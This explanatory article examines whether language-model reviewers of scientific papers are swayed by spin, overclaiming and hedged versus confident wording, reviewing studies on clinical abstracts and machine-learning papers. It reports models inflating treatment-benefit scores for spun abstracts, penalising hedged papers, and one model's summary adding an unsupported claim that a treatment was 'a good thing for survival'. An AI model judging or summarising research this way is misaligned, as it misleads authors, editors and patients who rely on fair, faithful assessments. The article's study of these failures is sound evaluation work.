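# How Spin, Overclaiming and Confident Framing Affect Language-Model Reviewers

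## What is being tested, and what a good reviewer should do

A language-model reviewer is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that someone has asked to judge a scientific text by giving a score, a written review, or a recommendation to accept or reject. Several research groups have tried to find out how much this judgment changes when the evidence stays the same and only its presentation differs. They usually write up one study in two ways and compare the reviews.

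Such reviewers are already used in several parts of science. AAAI, which runs one of the large AI conferences, is adding one AI-written review to the human reviews of each main-track paper for its 2027 meeting. The AI review carries no rating, and people make the decisions. Models also comment on human reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an agent that sent feedback on more than 20,000 reviews at the AI conference ICLR. Reviewers also use models informally. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) use an AI-text detector's labels to estimate that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were AI-generated. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers at ICML, a machine-learning conference that banned language models for some reviewers and allowed others limited help.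 Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used one anyway. Of those with permission, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. In medicine, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, is testing AI tools in its own reviews.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But verdicts can vary widely between models. When Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four models to review 200 articles that leading journals had already published, the share that a model recommended rejecting or heavily revising ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Neither finding shows whether a given model would have reached the same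 verdict if the authors had written up the same study differently.

### Spin, overclaiming, hedges and boosters

Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, count both intentional and unintentional cases. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 earlier reports on spin, most of which found it to be common, and sorted the practices into four groups: claims that the study design cannot support, unjustified extrapolation or advice to clinicians, selective reporting, and presenting data in ways that make them look more robust or more favourable.

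Overclaiming is narrower than spin. It means stating a conclusion stronger or broader than the reported evidence supports. An author can spin a result without overclaiming by putting the flattering number first and keeping every sentence true.

The terms "hedge" and "booster" come from linguistics. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats hedges as expressions that qualify a writer's commitment to a claim ("may", "appears to") and boosters as expressions that stress certainty ("clearly", "demonstrates").

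An invented trial shows how these differ. Doctors give 200 people with chronic knee pain either a new drug or a placebo. The primary outcome, the measurement a trial names in advance as its main test, is pain after 12 weeks on a scale from 0 to 100. Average pain is 3 points lower with the drug. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 2 points worse to 8 points better. The p-value is 0.24, which means that a drug with no effect would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, that is a null result. The doctors also measure six secondary outcomes, and one of them, sleep quality, is significantly better with the drug (p = 0.03).

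| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Pain at 12 weeks was 3 points lower with the drug than with placebo (95% CI −2 to 8, p = 0.24). The trial did not show an effect on pain. |
| Hedged | Pain at 12 weeks appeared to be 3 points lower with the drug than with placebo (95% CI −2 to 8, p = 0.24). It seems that the trial did not show an effect on pain. |
| Confident | Pain at 12 weeks was 3 points lower with the drug than with placebo (95% CI −2 to 8, p = 0.24). The trial clearly did not show an effect on pain. |
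| Spun | The drug significantly improved sleep (p = 0.03), and patients taking it also had less pain. It is a promising treatment for chronic knee pain. |

The neutral, hedged and confident versions have the same numbers and conclusion, but a small change in wording would have made the confident version an overclaim. For example, it could have said "the trial clearly showed that the drug has no effect on pain". A null result does not by itself show that there is no effect, and the interval here still allows an improvement of 8 points.

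The spun version contains no false numbers, but it puts a secondary outcome first, omits the interval and p-value for pain, leaves out five other outcomes, and recommends the drug for an outcome it did not significantly improve.

### Four changes and the right response to each

A model that scores the spun version above the neutral one might be reacting to the word "promising", the missing p-value, the recommendation, or just a significant result. A good reviewer would treat each differently, so an experiment has to measure their effects separately.

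If only the wording of a paper changes, a reviewer's judgment of its soundness should not. A muddled version may fairly lose a point for clarity, since a reader has to be able to follow a paper in order to check it. AAAI lists the soundness of claims and the clarity of exposition as separate criteria. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise accept that clarity legitimately matters while asking whether rhetoric shifts judgments of merit. A single overall score mixes soundness and clarity, which is one reason to ask the model for separate ratings as well.

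Hedges in an ordinary paper can carry information, because authors know things about their data that reviewers don't, and an author who writes "may" could be signalling a private worry. Hedges don't carry that information in a paired rewrite (two versions of one paper that differ in presentation but should share the same scientific content) when a language model has inserted them without access to the data. The reviewer can't know that, so some reaction to hedging might come from a habit that is sensible for ordinary papers. But anyone can write confidently, so a reviewer that rewards confidence will favor authors who are willing to sound sure over those who express honest doubts.

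Changing which results appear, or which come first, is a different kind of intervention. If every number is still there and only the emphasis has shifted, a good reviewer goes back to the primary outcome and reaches the same view as before. If some results have been removed, the reader knows less. If the drug in the knee trial did nothing and the six secondary outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A reader needs to see all six to discount the favorable sleep result accordingly, so a model that rates the trimmed version higher may be reasoning correctly from the information it has. It can still be expected to point out that the primary outcome result is missing and to withhold judgment until someone supplies it.

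Lazarus and colleagues cite a real abstract on internet-based therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder that listed gains in symptoms and general functioning but left out the lack of improvement in quality of life. A reviewer with the full paper can catch this omission by comparing the abstract with the results. Chiu and colleagues distinguish it from outcome reporting bias, in which the report omits a planned outcome altogether. Even a careful reading of the whole paper may not reveal that, so the reviewer needs the trial's protocol.

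An unsupported claim should lower the score. Another example from Lazarus and colleagues is a retrospective study of 66 patients, which concluded that automated chest compression "resulted in a higher rate of survival to hospital". The adjusted odds ratio was 1.69, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.63, so the data were compatible with worse survival as well as better. The causal wording was doubtful anyway because the study was not randomised. An overclaim doesn't make the data worse and is easy to correct, so a stray one deserves only a small deduction and a request for correction. If the whole case for publication depends on the overclaim, the deduction should be large. In both cases, a reviewer that gives the same score to versions with and without the overclaim fails the test, though equal scores would be a pass if the two versions made the same claims in different words.

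The line between wording and claims therefore matters, and it is blurry. Deleting "may" from a sentence that rests on weak evidence turns a fair statement into an overclaim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe this as a central challenge in designing their rewrites, and they instructed the rewriting model to vary how cautious a claim sounds without changing its scope, evidence or meaning. Some slips are still likely. If the confident version slips into overclaiming, a good reviewer would score it lower, so such slips don't justify a model scoring it higher. Slips in the hedged version are harder to interpret, because heavy hedging can weaken a claim enough to reduce the paper's contribution, and some loss of score would then be fair.

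Changing the outcome itself changes the science. Imagine that the knee trial had found an 8-point reduction in pain, with an interval from 3 to 13. A reviewer should then conclude that the drug probably works, but should rate the methods the same, because the randomisation, the number of patients and the width of the interval haven't changed. Whether the overall score may rise depends partly on what the journal wants. A result can fairly count as more important because of what it shows about the world, but statistical significance alone is a poor guide to importance. A null result for a drug that millions already take could matter more than a small success for a new one.

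Some experiments make more than one of these changes at once. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 conference papers without human oversight, and scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the edits were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support. The average increase may therefore include some reward for overclaiming as well as for style, and it does not separate the two.

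### How to measure an effect

One model will accept most of the papers that another rejects, so a raw score means little by itself. It is more useful to compare the scores that the same model gives to two versions of the same paper. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest example of this design. It repeatedly sent identical manuscripts to a model, changing only the supposed author's name and university, which was possible because the model kept no memory between requests. This tests for bias about who wrote a paper, not about how it is presented. Experiments on presentation use the same logic but have to change the text, so they also have to check that the content stayed the same.

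Here are invented scores, from 1 to 10, for a confident and a hedged version of each of ten papers. A score above 4.5 counts as acceptance, the threshold Macharla Vasu and colleagues use.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Hedged | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

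The mean difference within pairs is 0.4 points (4/10) in favour of the confident version. The confident version wins 40% of pairs, the hedged version wins 10%, and the rest are ties. A decision flip is a pair in which the model accepts one version and rejects the other. Papers 2 and 3 flip in favour of the confident version, a rate of 20%, and paper 5 flips in favour of the hedged one, a rate of 10%. Paper 4's scores differ by a point without a flip because both versions fall below the acceptance threshold.

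These results could be luck. Leaving out the ties, confidence won four of five pairs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, 37.5% of the time. This calculation is a sign test, and ten papers are far too few for it.

The other check is to have the model review an unchanged text several times. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of the scores for a single paper was 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If *s* is this standard deviation, random variation alone gives the average difference over *n* pairs a standard error of √2 × *s* / √*n*. For ten pairs, that is about 0.21 points with GPT-5.5 and 0.55 with Gemini, so the gap of 0.4 in the example would be suggestive with GPT-5.5 but indistinguishable from noise with Gemini. For the 504 papers in their main experiment, the standard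 errors fall to 0.03 and 0.08, and a gap of 0.4 would be clear with either model.

Flips need particular care because noise produces them too. When the same researchers compared versions in more and less native-like English, the model GLM4.7 accepted only the more native-like version of 12.0% of papers and only the less native-like version of 12.2%. Nearly a quarter of the papers flipped, but almost equally in each direction, so the relevant measure is the imbalance between the two directions. A low number of flips can also mislead. Qwen3 VL's scores averaged about 8, so far above the threshold that they could shift noticeably without changing any decisions.

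Li and colleagues count acceptances differently, as the share of reviews with a rating of 6 or more. They also control for the effect of rewriting itself, which simple before-and-after comparisons do not. Rewriting a paper can raise its score whatever the direction of the changes, perhaps because the new text is smoother. So they make two rewrites with opposite aims, for example one that plays up the favourable comparisons and one that plays them down, and compare both with the original. If the original averages 5.0, the emphatic version 5.4 and the subdued version 5.2, the emphatic version has gained 0.4, but only the 0.2 difference between the two rewrites reflects the direction of the emphasis.

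## Clinical abstracts with and without spin

Readers can check a clinical trial's abstract for spin by comparing it with the trial's primary outcome. Several teams have done this for hundreds of trials, and others have run experiments on how spun abstracts affect doctors. In 2025, a group gave 22 language models the same abstracts that doctors had read in one of those experiments.

### How common spin is

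Spin is most common when the main result is disappointing. Chiu and colleagues collected five estimates of how often spin appears in the abstracts of trials that aimed to show one treatment was better than another but had a non-significant primary outcome. The median was 60.5%, with a range of 40.0% to 68.1%. Two other estimates, from trials not selected for null results, were 9.6% and 22.9%. The teams behind these estimates defined spin differently, so the comparison is rough.

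The severity of spin also varies. Researchers usually call spin "high" when the conclusion leaves out the non-significant primary outcome, expresses no uncertainty and asks for no further trials. Across the reports that Chiu and colleagues pooled, 30% of abstracts from trials with non-significant results (141 of 474) had conclusions with high spin. Spin appears milder in cardiology. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) examined 93 trials with null primary outcomes from six leading journals and found some spin in 57% of the abstracts but high spin in only five conclusions. More typically, authors acknowledged the null result and then stressed a significant secondary one. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports a higher rate, with some spin in 40 of 51 such abstracts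 (78%).

All of these counts involve some judgment. Khan and colleagues had two people classify every report and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the section of the article, which is decent agreement but leaves room for dispute about individual cases.

Khan and colleagues also point out that the abstracts they studied had already been through peer review, so human reviewers and editors at some of the best medical journals had let this much spin through. We don't know how much more they removed before publication, but a language-model reviewer that misses spin is making a mistake that human reviewers often make too.

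### What spin does to human readers

For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials, each with a null primary outcome and a spun conclusion, and rewrote them without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, either an original or a rewritten one, so each text had only about five readers. All the clinicians had research experience, as corresponding authors on trial reports, trial investigators or reviewers of French national grants, and none knew the study's hypothesis.

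The clinicians answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The group averages below come from The ASCO Post's news report on the trial, *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 | 0.07 to 1.35 | 0.030 |
| How rigorous was the method? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | −1.13 to −0.05 | 0.034 |
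| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | about −0.9 to 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 | 0.08 to 1.47 | 0.029 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 | about 0.0 to 1.3 | 0.061 |

The two approximate intervals are derived from the p-values. The published abstract gives the upper end of the interval for rigour as 0.05, but this must be missing a minus sign, because only −0.05 puts −0.59 in the middle and fits the p-value of 0.034.

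Spin had a real but modest effect on perceived benefit. Both averages are well below the midpoint of the scale, so the clinicians doubted the benefit even when they read the spun version. The interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 2.8 points, so the shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two clinicians reading the same abstract would typically have differed by much more.

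Although spin raised clinicians' ratings of the treatment's benefit, they rated the same trial as less rigorous when they read a spun abstract. They may have had good reason to, since some of the spun abstracts did not identify the primary outcome or reported it incompletely. A journal reviewer's task is closer to judging rigour than to judging benefit, so it is far from clear that spin would have helped these papers if the same clinicians had refereed them.

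Spin has shifted other readers' ratings much more, or not at all. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, gave 900 people, almost all of them patients or caregivers, a news story about a drug, either as published or rewritten without spin. Those who read the spun story rated the drug's likely benefit higher by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early non-randomised trials and 2.3 for later randomised ones, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. But the researchers had also added cautions to the neutral stories. For example, a reader told that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients has a sound reason to give a lower score.

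In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) used abstracts with and without spin for an invented trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. In the versions with a non-significant result, patients on Naranex improved by 1.31 points more on a disability scale (interval −0.08 to 2.70, p = 0.06). The spun abstract gave the same figures but added significant subgroup results, phrases such as "much better" and the claim, in its title, that Naranex improved patients' condition. Readers rated the statement "Naranex is better than Bulofil" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The median was 1 without spin and 6 with it. About four in five of the 297 participants were students.

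Spin accounts for only part of the five-point gap, because the neutral readers also went wrong by overreacting to the words "no statistically significant difference". The trial's results leaned towards Naranex and just missed the usual cutoff for significance, so flat disagreement was no better justified than strong agreement. An answer near the middle would have been the most defensible.

A Japanese trial called DOCTOR is the most useful of these experiments for separating the effect of wording from that of missing information. The researchers rewrote only the conclusions of real abstracts, and where an original had left out the primary result, they restored it in both versions. Primary care physicians rated the treatment's benefit nearly the same whether or not the conclusion was overstated (a difference of 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42). They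 did notice the overstatement, and rated those conclusions almost a full point less valid. An inflated conclusion may therefore have little effect on a doctor's view of a treatment when the abstract reports the primary result.

Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the DOCTOR data in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, counting a validity score below 5 as the right response to an overstated conclusion. Only 159 of 286 physicians (56%) scored the overstated conclusion that low. Those who had led clinical research had nearly three times the odds of responding correctly, but they also gave low scores to sound conclusions more often. Only 47 of 94 rated sound conclusions at 5 or above, compared with 112 of 187 other physicians, so some of their apparent skill at spotting spin is general suspicion.

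Physiotherapists did worse at spotting spin. *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) reports that most of those who read a spun abstract did not recognise the spin. The spin moderately raised their confidence in the treatment.

### The same abstracts and 22 models

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, asked 22 language models the same five questions about the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from the 2014 trial. Seven models were commercial, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Eight were general models with openly available weights, such as Meta's Llama 3, and seven were open models adapted for medicine. The models had to answer each question with only a number from 0 to 10. The researchers turned off random variation in the models' output, so repeated runs should give the same scores.

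In a separate test, each model received a short definition of spin and judged, yes or no, whether an abstract contained any. Mean accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The best model reached 0.97, or about 58 of the 60 abstracts. A few models scored exactly 0.50 because they gave every abstract the same label.

On the benefit question, the models rated the treatment an average of 3.38 points higher when they read the spun version, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. All 22 models had a larger gap than the clinicians' average, and for 21 of them the gap exceeded 1.35, the upper end of the clinicians' interval.

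| Type of model | Number | Mean gap in benefit score | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 7 | 3.09 | 2.50 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 3.90 (GPT-3.5) |
| General, open weights | 8 | 3.61 | 2.20 (Llama 3 8B) | 6.00 (Olmo 2 13B) |
| Biomedical, open weights | 7 | 3.41 | 1.24 (BioMedGPT 7B) | 6.05 (AlpaCare 7B) |

Neither medical training nor larger size reliably reduced the gap. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a gap of 4.40, twice that of the 8-billion version, and larger models also had larger gaps in two of the biomedical families, Med42 and OpenBioLLM. In Llama 2, however, the largest model had the smallest gap.

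A model can have a small gap because it barely responds to what the abstracts say. One that gives every abstract a 7, for example, has a gap of zero. This may partly explain why BioMedGPT had the smallest gap, since its average scores for the spun and neutral versions were identical under two variants of the prompt. A larger model could have a larger gap simply because it responds more to the text, including the parts that should affect its score.

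The effects were smaller on the other four questions. Most models gave the spun version a bigger advantage than the clinicians did when rating the study's importance, their interest in the full article and the case for another trial. On rigour, they were only slightly more favourable to the spun version than the clinicians, who had marked it down by 0.59. This limits how well the results apply to peer review, because the large effect was on judgements of whether a treatment works, and none of the five questions was about whether a journal should publish the paper.

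### One pair in detail

One of the trials involved women with abnormal cervical smear results. It tested whether adding a second procedure, "intervention A", to colposcopy (an examination of the cervix with a magnifying instrument) would find more precancerous changes. Yun and colleagues print the main results and conclusions of both versions of the abstract, along with the scores from GPT-4o Mini, a small commercial model.

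| | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | In women with mildly abnormal smears, true-positive rates of 14.4% with A and 11.4% without (one-sided p = 0.035). Similar rates in women with more serious abnormalities. | True-positive rates of 21.8% with A (238 of 1,090) and 19.9% without (218 of 1,096), p = 0.143. No significant difference. |
| Conclusion | Adding A gives a clinically meaningful increase in detection for women with mildly abnormal smears. | Adding A was not more effective than colposcopy alone for women with mildly abnormal smears. |
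| Benefit score | 7 | 3 |

A score of 7 seems too high for the evidence in the spun version, which gives figures for one subgroup but none for the whole trial. The p-value is one-sided, meaning that the test counted only differences in the hoped-for direction, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.07. The authors nevertheless call the increase "clinically meaningful".

The neutral version's conclusion that adding A "was not more effective" is itself an overclaim. Its counts are consistent with a change in the detection rate of between −1.5 and 5.4 percentage points, so there may have been no benefit or a fairly useful one. "Did not show an increase" would have been accurate. The conclusion also applies the claim to women with mildly abnormal smears, the subgroup with the more encouraging figures. A model that accepts this conclusion will score the treatment too low.

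At least three differences between the two versions contribute to the 4-point gap. The neutral version includes an unfavourable result that the spun one omits, which is a good reason to score the neutral version lower. The spun conclusion also exaggerates the benefit, while the neutral conclusion exaggerates the lack of it. The design does not separate the effects of these differences.

### Recognising spin without resisting it

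Yun and colleagues found that even the six models that correctly labelled whether abstracts contained spin more than 80% of the time were generally more affected by it than the clinicians. On a further set of 150 abstracts, the effect of spin again varied widely between models, regardless of how well they detected it. GPT-4o Mini detected spin best on that set, with an accuracy of 0.77, but its gap on the original 30 pairs was 3.57, slightly worse than average.

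This is the paper's most interesting finding, and differences between the two prompts offer a fairly mundane explanation. The detection prompt defines spin and instructs the model to look for it. The benefit prompt doesn't mention spin, instructs the model to rely on the information in the abstract, and leaves no room for written reasoning. A model can fail to use its knowledge of spin under those conditions. Consistent with this, the gap shrank when models answered both questions together.

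The detection test may also be fairly easy. The rewritten abstracts tend to state plainly that a treatment did not work, while the originals end positively. A model could sort many of them by tone alone, without comparing the conclusion with the numbers. High accuracy on this test would then be weak evidence that the model could identify what the trial had found.

The comparison with people is incomplete because the 2014 trial did not ask the clinicians to identify spin. The closest human evidence comes from DOCTOR, where physicians rated the overstated conclusions lower and did not change their view of the treatment. But those physicians could see the primary result in both versions, and the models often could not.

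Spin also carries over into the summaries that models write. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models summarise the abstracts in language for a fifth grader, then had other models rate the treatment from the summaries alone. Summaries of spun abstracts again received higher benefit scores. For example, when Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised the neutral abstract of a trial in children with leukaemia, it wrote that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine. Its summary of the spun version reported that survival was about the same, but added that girls did better than boys on the treatment and that using it was "a good thing for survival".

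A faithful summary of a one-sided abstract will be one-sided, and a model can't restore results that it wasn't given. The leukaemia example is worse, because the summary contradicts itself on the main point. Only models rated these summaries, though, so how much the summaries would mislead parents or patients is unknown.

### Are models more susceptible than people?

Yun and colleagues conclude that the models are more susceptible to spin than human experts. In their data, the models respond more strongly than the experts to the difference between the versions with and without spin. Whether that makes the models more gullible depends on how strong the response should be.

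In the colposcopy pair, the rewritten abstract contains a result that the original omits. Other pairs probably differ in the same way, because the 2014 trial's list of spin types includes incomplete reporting of the primary outcome, so part of the gap is warranted. This cannot by itself explain why the clinicians' gap was 0.71 points and the models' 3.38, since both read the same texts, but it does affect which group made the larger error. If the right gap is zero, the models' error is nearly five times the clinicians'. If the right gap is 2 points, the clinicians' gap was about 1.3 points too small and the models' about 1.4 points too large, so the errors are nearly equal.

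No one has established how much ratings of the spun and neutral versions of these abstracts should differ. It would help to test a third version of each abstract that keeps the spun wording but restores the missing primary result. Any remaining difference in ratings between that version and the neutral one would have to come from emphasis and wording. DOCTOR did roughly this with physicians and found almost no effect on perceived benefit, but Yun and colleagues did not include such a version.

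Yun and colleagues also tested 150 real spun abstracts from trials in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity, with neutral versions that GPT-4o wrote using the instructions from the 2014 trial. The average gap in benefit scores fell from 3.38 to 1.99. The researchers suggest the gap shrank because a model did the rewriting instead of a human expert. This is plausible, since GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in, and average detection accuracy also fell, to 0.60. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o was given the abstract, as they describe, and not the full trial report. It could then tone down a conclusion but could not supply a missing result, so the smaller gap would be nearer to the effect of presentation alone, which would still be large. Neither explanation can be confirmed, because the medical fields also changed and no clinicians rated these abstracts.

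The choice of human readers matters at least as much. People who run cancer trials and review grants know that most new treatments disappoint and how authors write up null results, which is consistent with their low ratings for both versions. Their ratings may vary little between abstracts, even when one reports a real success. If so, the small gap between their ratings of the two versions reflects strong prior beliefs more than skill at seeing through spin. Abstracts from trials with clearly positive results would have been a useful control, because a skilled reader should react strongly to those and only weakly to spin.

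The models' responses were closer to those of less expert readers. Patients and caregivers who read news stories shifted their answers by 1.7 to 2.3 points, which overlaps with the range of the 22 models. Students reading about Naranex shifted theirs by five points out of a possible six. Neither group read the cancer abstracts, and the questions and scales were not all the same, so no exact ranking is possible. The data support saying that the models are more responsive than experienced trialists reading the same abstracts, but not that they are more susceptible than humans in general.

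Clinicians also had time to think before choosing a number, while the models had to answer immediately. In DOCTOR, the median time to read and rate an abstract was 162 seconds. It makes little difference that each clinician read one abstract while each model scored all 60. Random assignment makes the two groups of clinicians comparable on average, and a model that receives one abstract per request can't compare the versions either. But having only one rating from each clinician makes the human estimate less precise, which is why the clinicians' interval is so wide.

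The best commercial models had gaps of 2.50, more than three times the clinicians' average and nearly twice the upper end of the clinicians' interval. The gap therefore remains large without the small open models, which few people would choose as reviewers but which carry a lot of weight in averages over 22 models.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. The commercial ones all date from 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old. Current models can reason at length before they answer, which the test did not allow, and this might well narrow the gap. There appears to be no rerun of the benefit test on models from 2025 or 2026. More recent work has mostly concerned detection. Windisch (2026) tested whether commercial models can find spin in 250 cancer trials. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) used open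 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to check whether the outcome a paper reports matches the planned one. Neither study tests how much spin changes a model's view of a treatment. The figure of 3.38 is therefore good evidence about older models, and the same 30 pairs are worth running on current ones.

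## Hedged against confident wording in full papers

The two versions of each cancer abstract differed in results and conclusions as well as tone, so their scores can't isolate the effect of tone. An experiment that Macharla Vasu and colleagues published in October 2026 comes closer to doing so. They took 504 machine-learning papers, tried to change only how confident the wording was, and collected reviews of both versions from six language models. All six preferred the confident version more often than the hedged one. Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging, with little sign of a reward for confidence.

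### Making the two versions

The papers were ICLR 2026 submissions, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. The researchers removed the authors' names, cut off the appendices and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper one section at a time. They used one prompt to request fewer hedges and more boosters, and another to request the reverse. In both prompts, they prohibited changes to results, numbers, citations and technical terms.

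The researchers also put passages from their own paper through this process. These phrases come from the results.

| Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| "consistent with" | "fully consistent with" | "would seem consistent with" |
| papers "also differ" in quality | papers "invariably differ" | papers "tend also to differ" |
| the rewrite "should preserve" the content | the rewrite "preserves" it | it "should, as far as possible, preserve" it |
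| "we therefore evaluate" | "we therefore evaluate" | "we therefore attempt to assess" |

Some of these edits change the meaning as well as the tone. "Invariably differ" is a stronger claim than "also differ", and "the rewrite preserves" turns a requirement into a statement that the researchers met it. "Attempt to assess" leaves open whether the assessment succeeded. A careful reviewer would have some reason to mark down either the hedged or the confident version.

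The researchers checked automatically whether the content had changed, and both versions scored at least 0.998 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals. This is weak reassurance, because 80% of the sentences in the confident versions and 72% in the hedged ones were identical to the originals, and deleting a "may" barely changes the score. AlignScore, which estimates whether one text supports the statements in another, is more sensitive. It gave 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the hedged ones. When the researchers removed all hedges and boosters, the hedged score rose to 0.935 and the confident score stayed the same. Hedging words therefore explain a little over half of the gap, and the hedged versions probably also differed slightly more from the originals in other ways.

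### What the six reviewers did

The commercial reviewers were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the open-weight reviewers were Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7. The researchers chose models whose training data ended before 2026, so that it would not include ICLR's acceptance decisions. Each model read one version at a time and wrote a full review with an overall rating from 1 to 10.

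| Reviewer | Confident version scores higher | Hedged version scores higher | Ratio | Mean gap in points | Accepts only the confident version | Accepts only the hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 0.14 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 0.41 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 0.22 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.51 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
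| Qwen3 VL (235B) | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 (358B) | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 0.78 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The remaining pairs are ties. The preference is statistically significant for every model, though only narrowly for Gemini (p = 0.01).

Sonnet 4.6 has the most lopsided results. It scored the confident version higher for about 200 papers and the hedged version higher for about 30. When it reviewed the same text repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.49 points, so two reviews of one paper will often differ by a point. Over 504 pairs, though, that noise gives the average gap between versions a standard error of only 0.03, and the observed gap of 0.41 is about 13 times as large.

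Sonnet's scores differed in 40% of pairs that compared more and less native-like English, and the differences were split almost evenly between the two styles, as expected from mostly random variation. With confident and hedged wording, the scores differed in only slightly more pairs (46%), but nearly all the differences went the same way.

Sonnet's decisions follow the same pattern. It accepted only the confident version of 106 papers and only the hedged version of 14, so it would accept 92 more papers if all 504 used confident wording than if all used hedged wording. The difference is large partly because Sonnet's average scores are close to the acceptance threshold. Gemma's average score gap was bigger, but it rated nearly every paper around 7 and its decisions almost never changed with the wording. Gemma would still not be a safe choice for a conference that accepts the top third of its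 submissions, because a half-point shift could move a paper far up or down the ranking.

The most affected model depends on the measure. Sonnet has the highest preference ratio, but GLM has the largest average gap, nearly twice Sonnet's. GLM's scores vary much more between repeated reviews, which gives the hedged version extra wins by chance and pulls the ratio towards 1. Gemini's ratio of 1.3 is low partly for the same reason. The ratios are therefore a poor way to rank the models, though they are good evidence that an effect exists.

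Sonnet's preference for the confident version barely changed when the researchers tested a shorter review prompt on 126 papers. The shorter prompt left out an instruction that might have encouraged this preference, which was not to give "unwarranted benefit of the doubt to vague or unconvincing sections". Sonnet preferred the confident version for 35% of papers and the hedged one for 4%, compared with 36% and 4% under the full prompt.

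### A penalty for hedging

The comparison with the original papers gives only limited support to Macharla Vasu and colleagues' conclusion that the reviewers reward confident rhetoric. All six models scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals, but only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma, scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Sonnet and Gemini scored the confident versions significantly below the originals.

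Rewriting itself may have lowered scores somewhat. The prompts told Opus 5 to delete all references to appendices, which the unmodified originals presumably kept, and a mention of further proofs or experiments could make a paper look better supported. The versions in more and less native-like English are therefore a better baseline than the originals, because they were rewritten in the same way, with the same deletions, but without any instruction to sound more or less sure overall.

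| Reviewer | Original | More native-like | Less native-like | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
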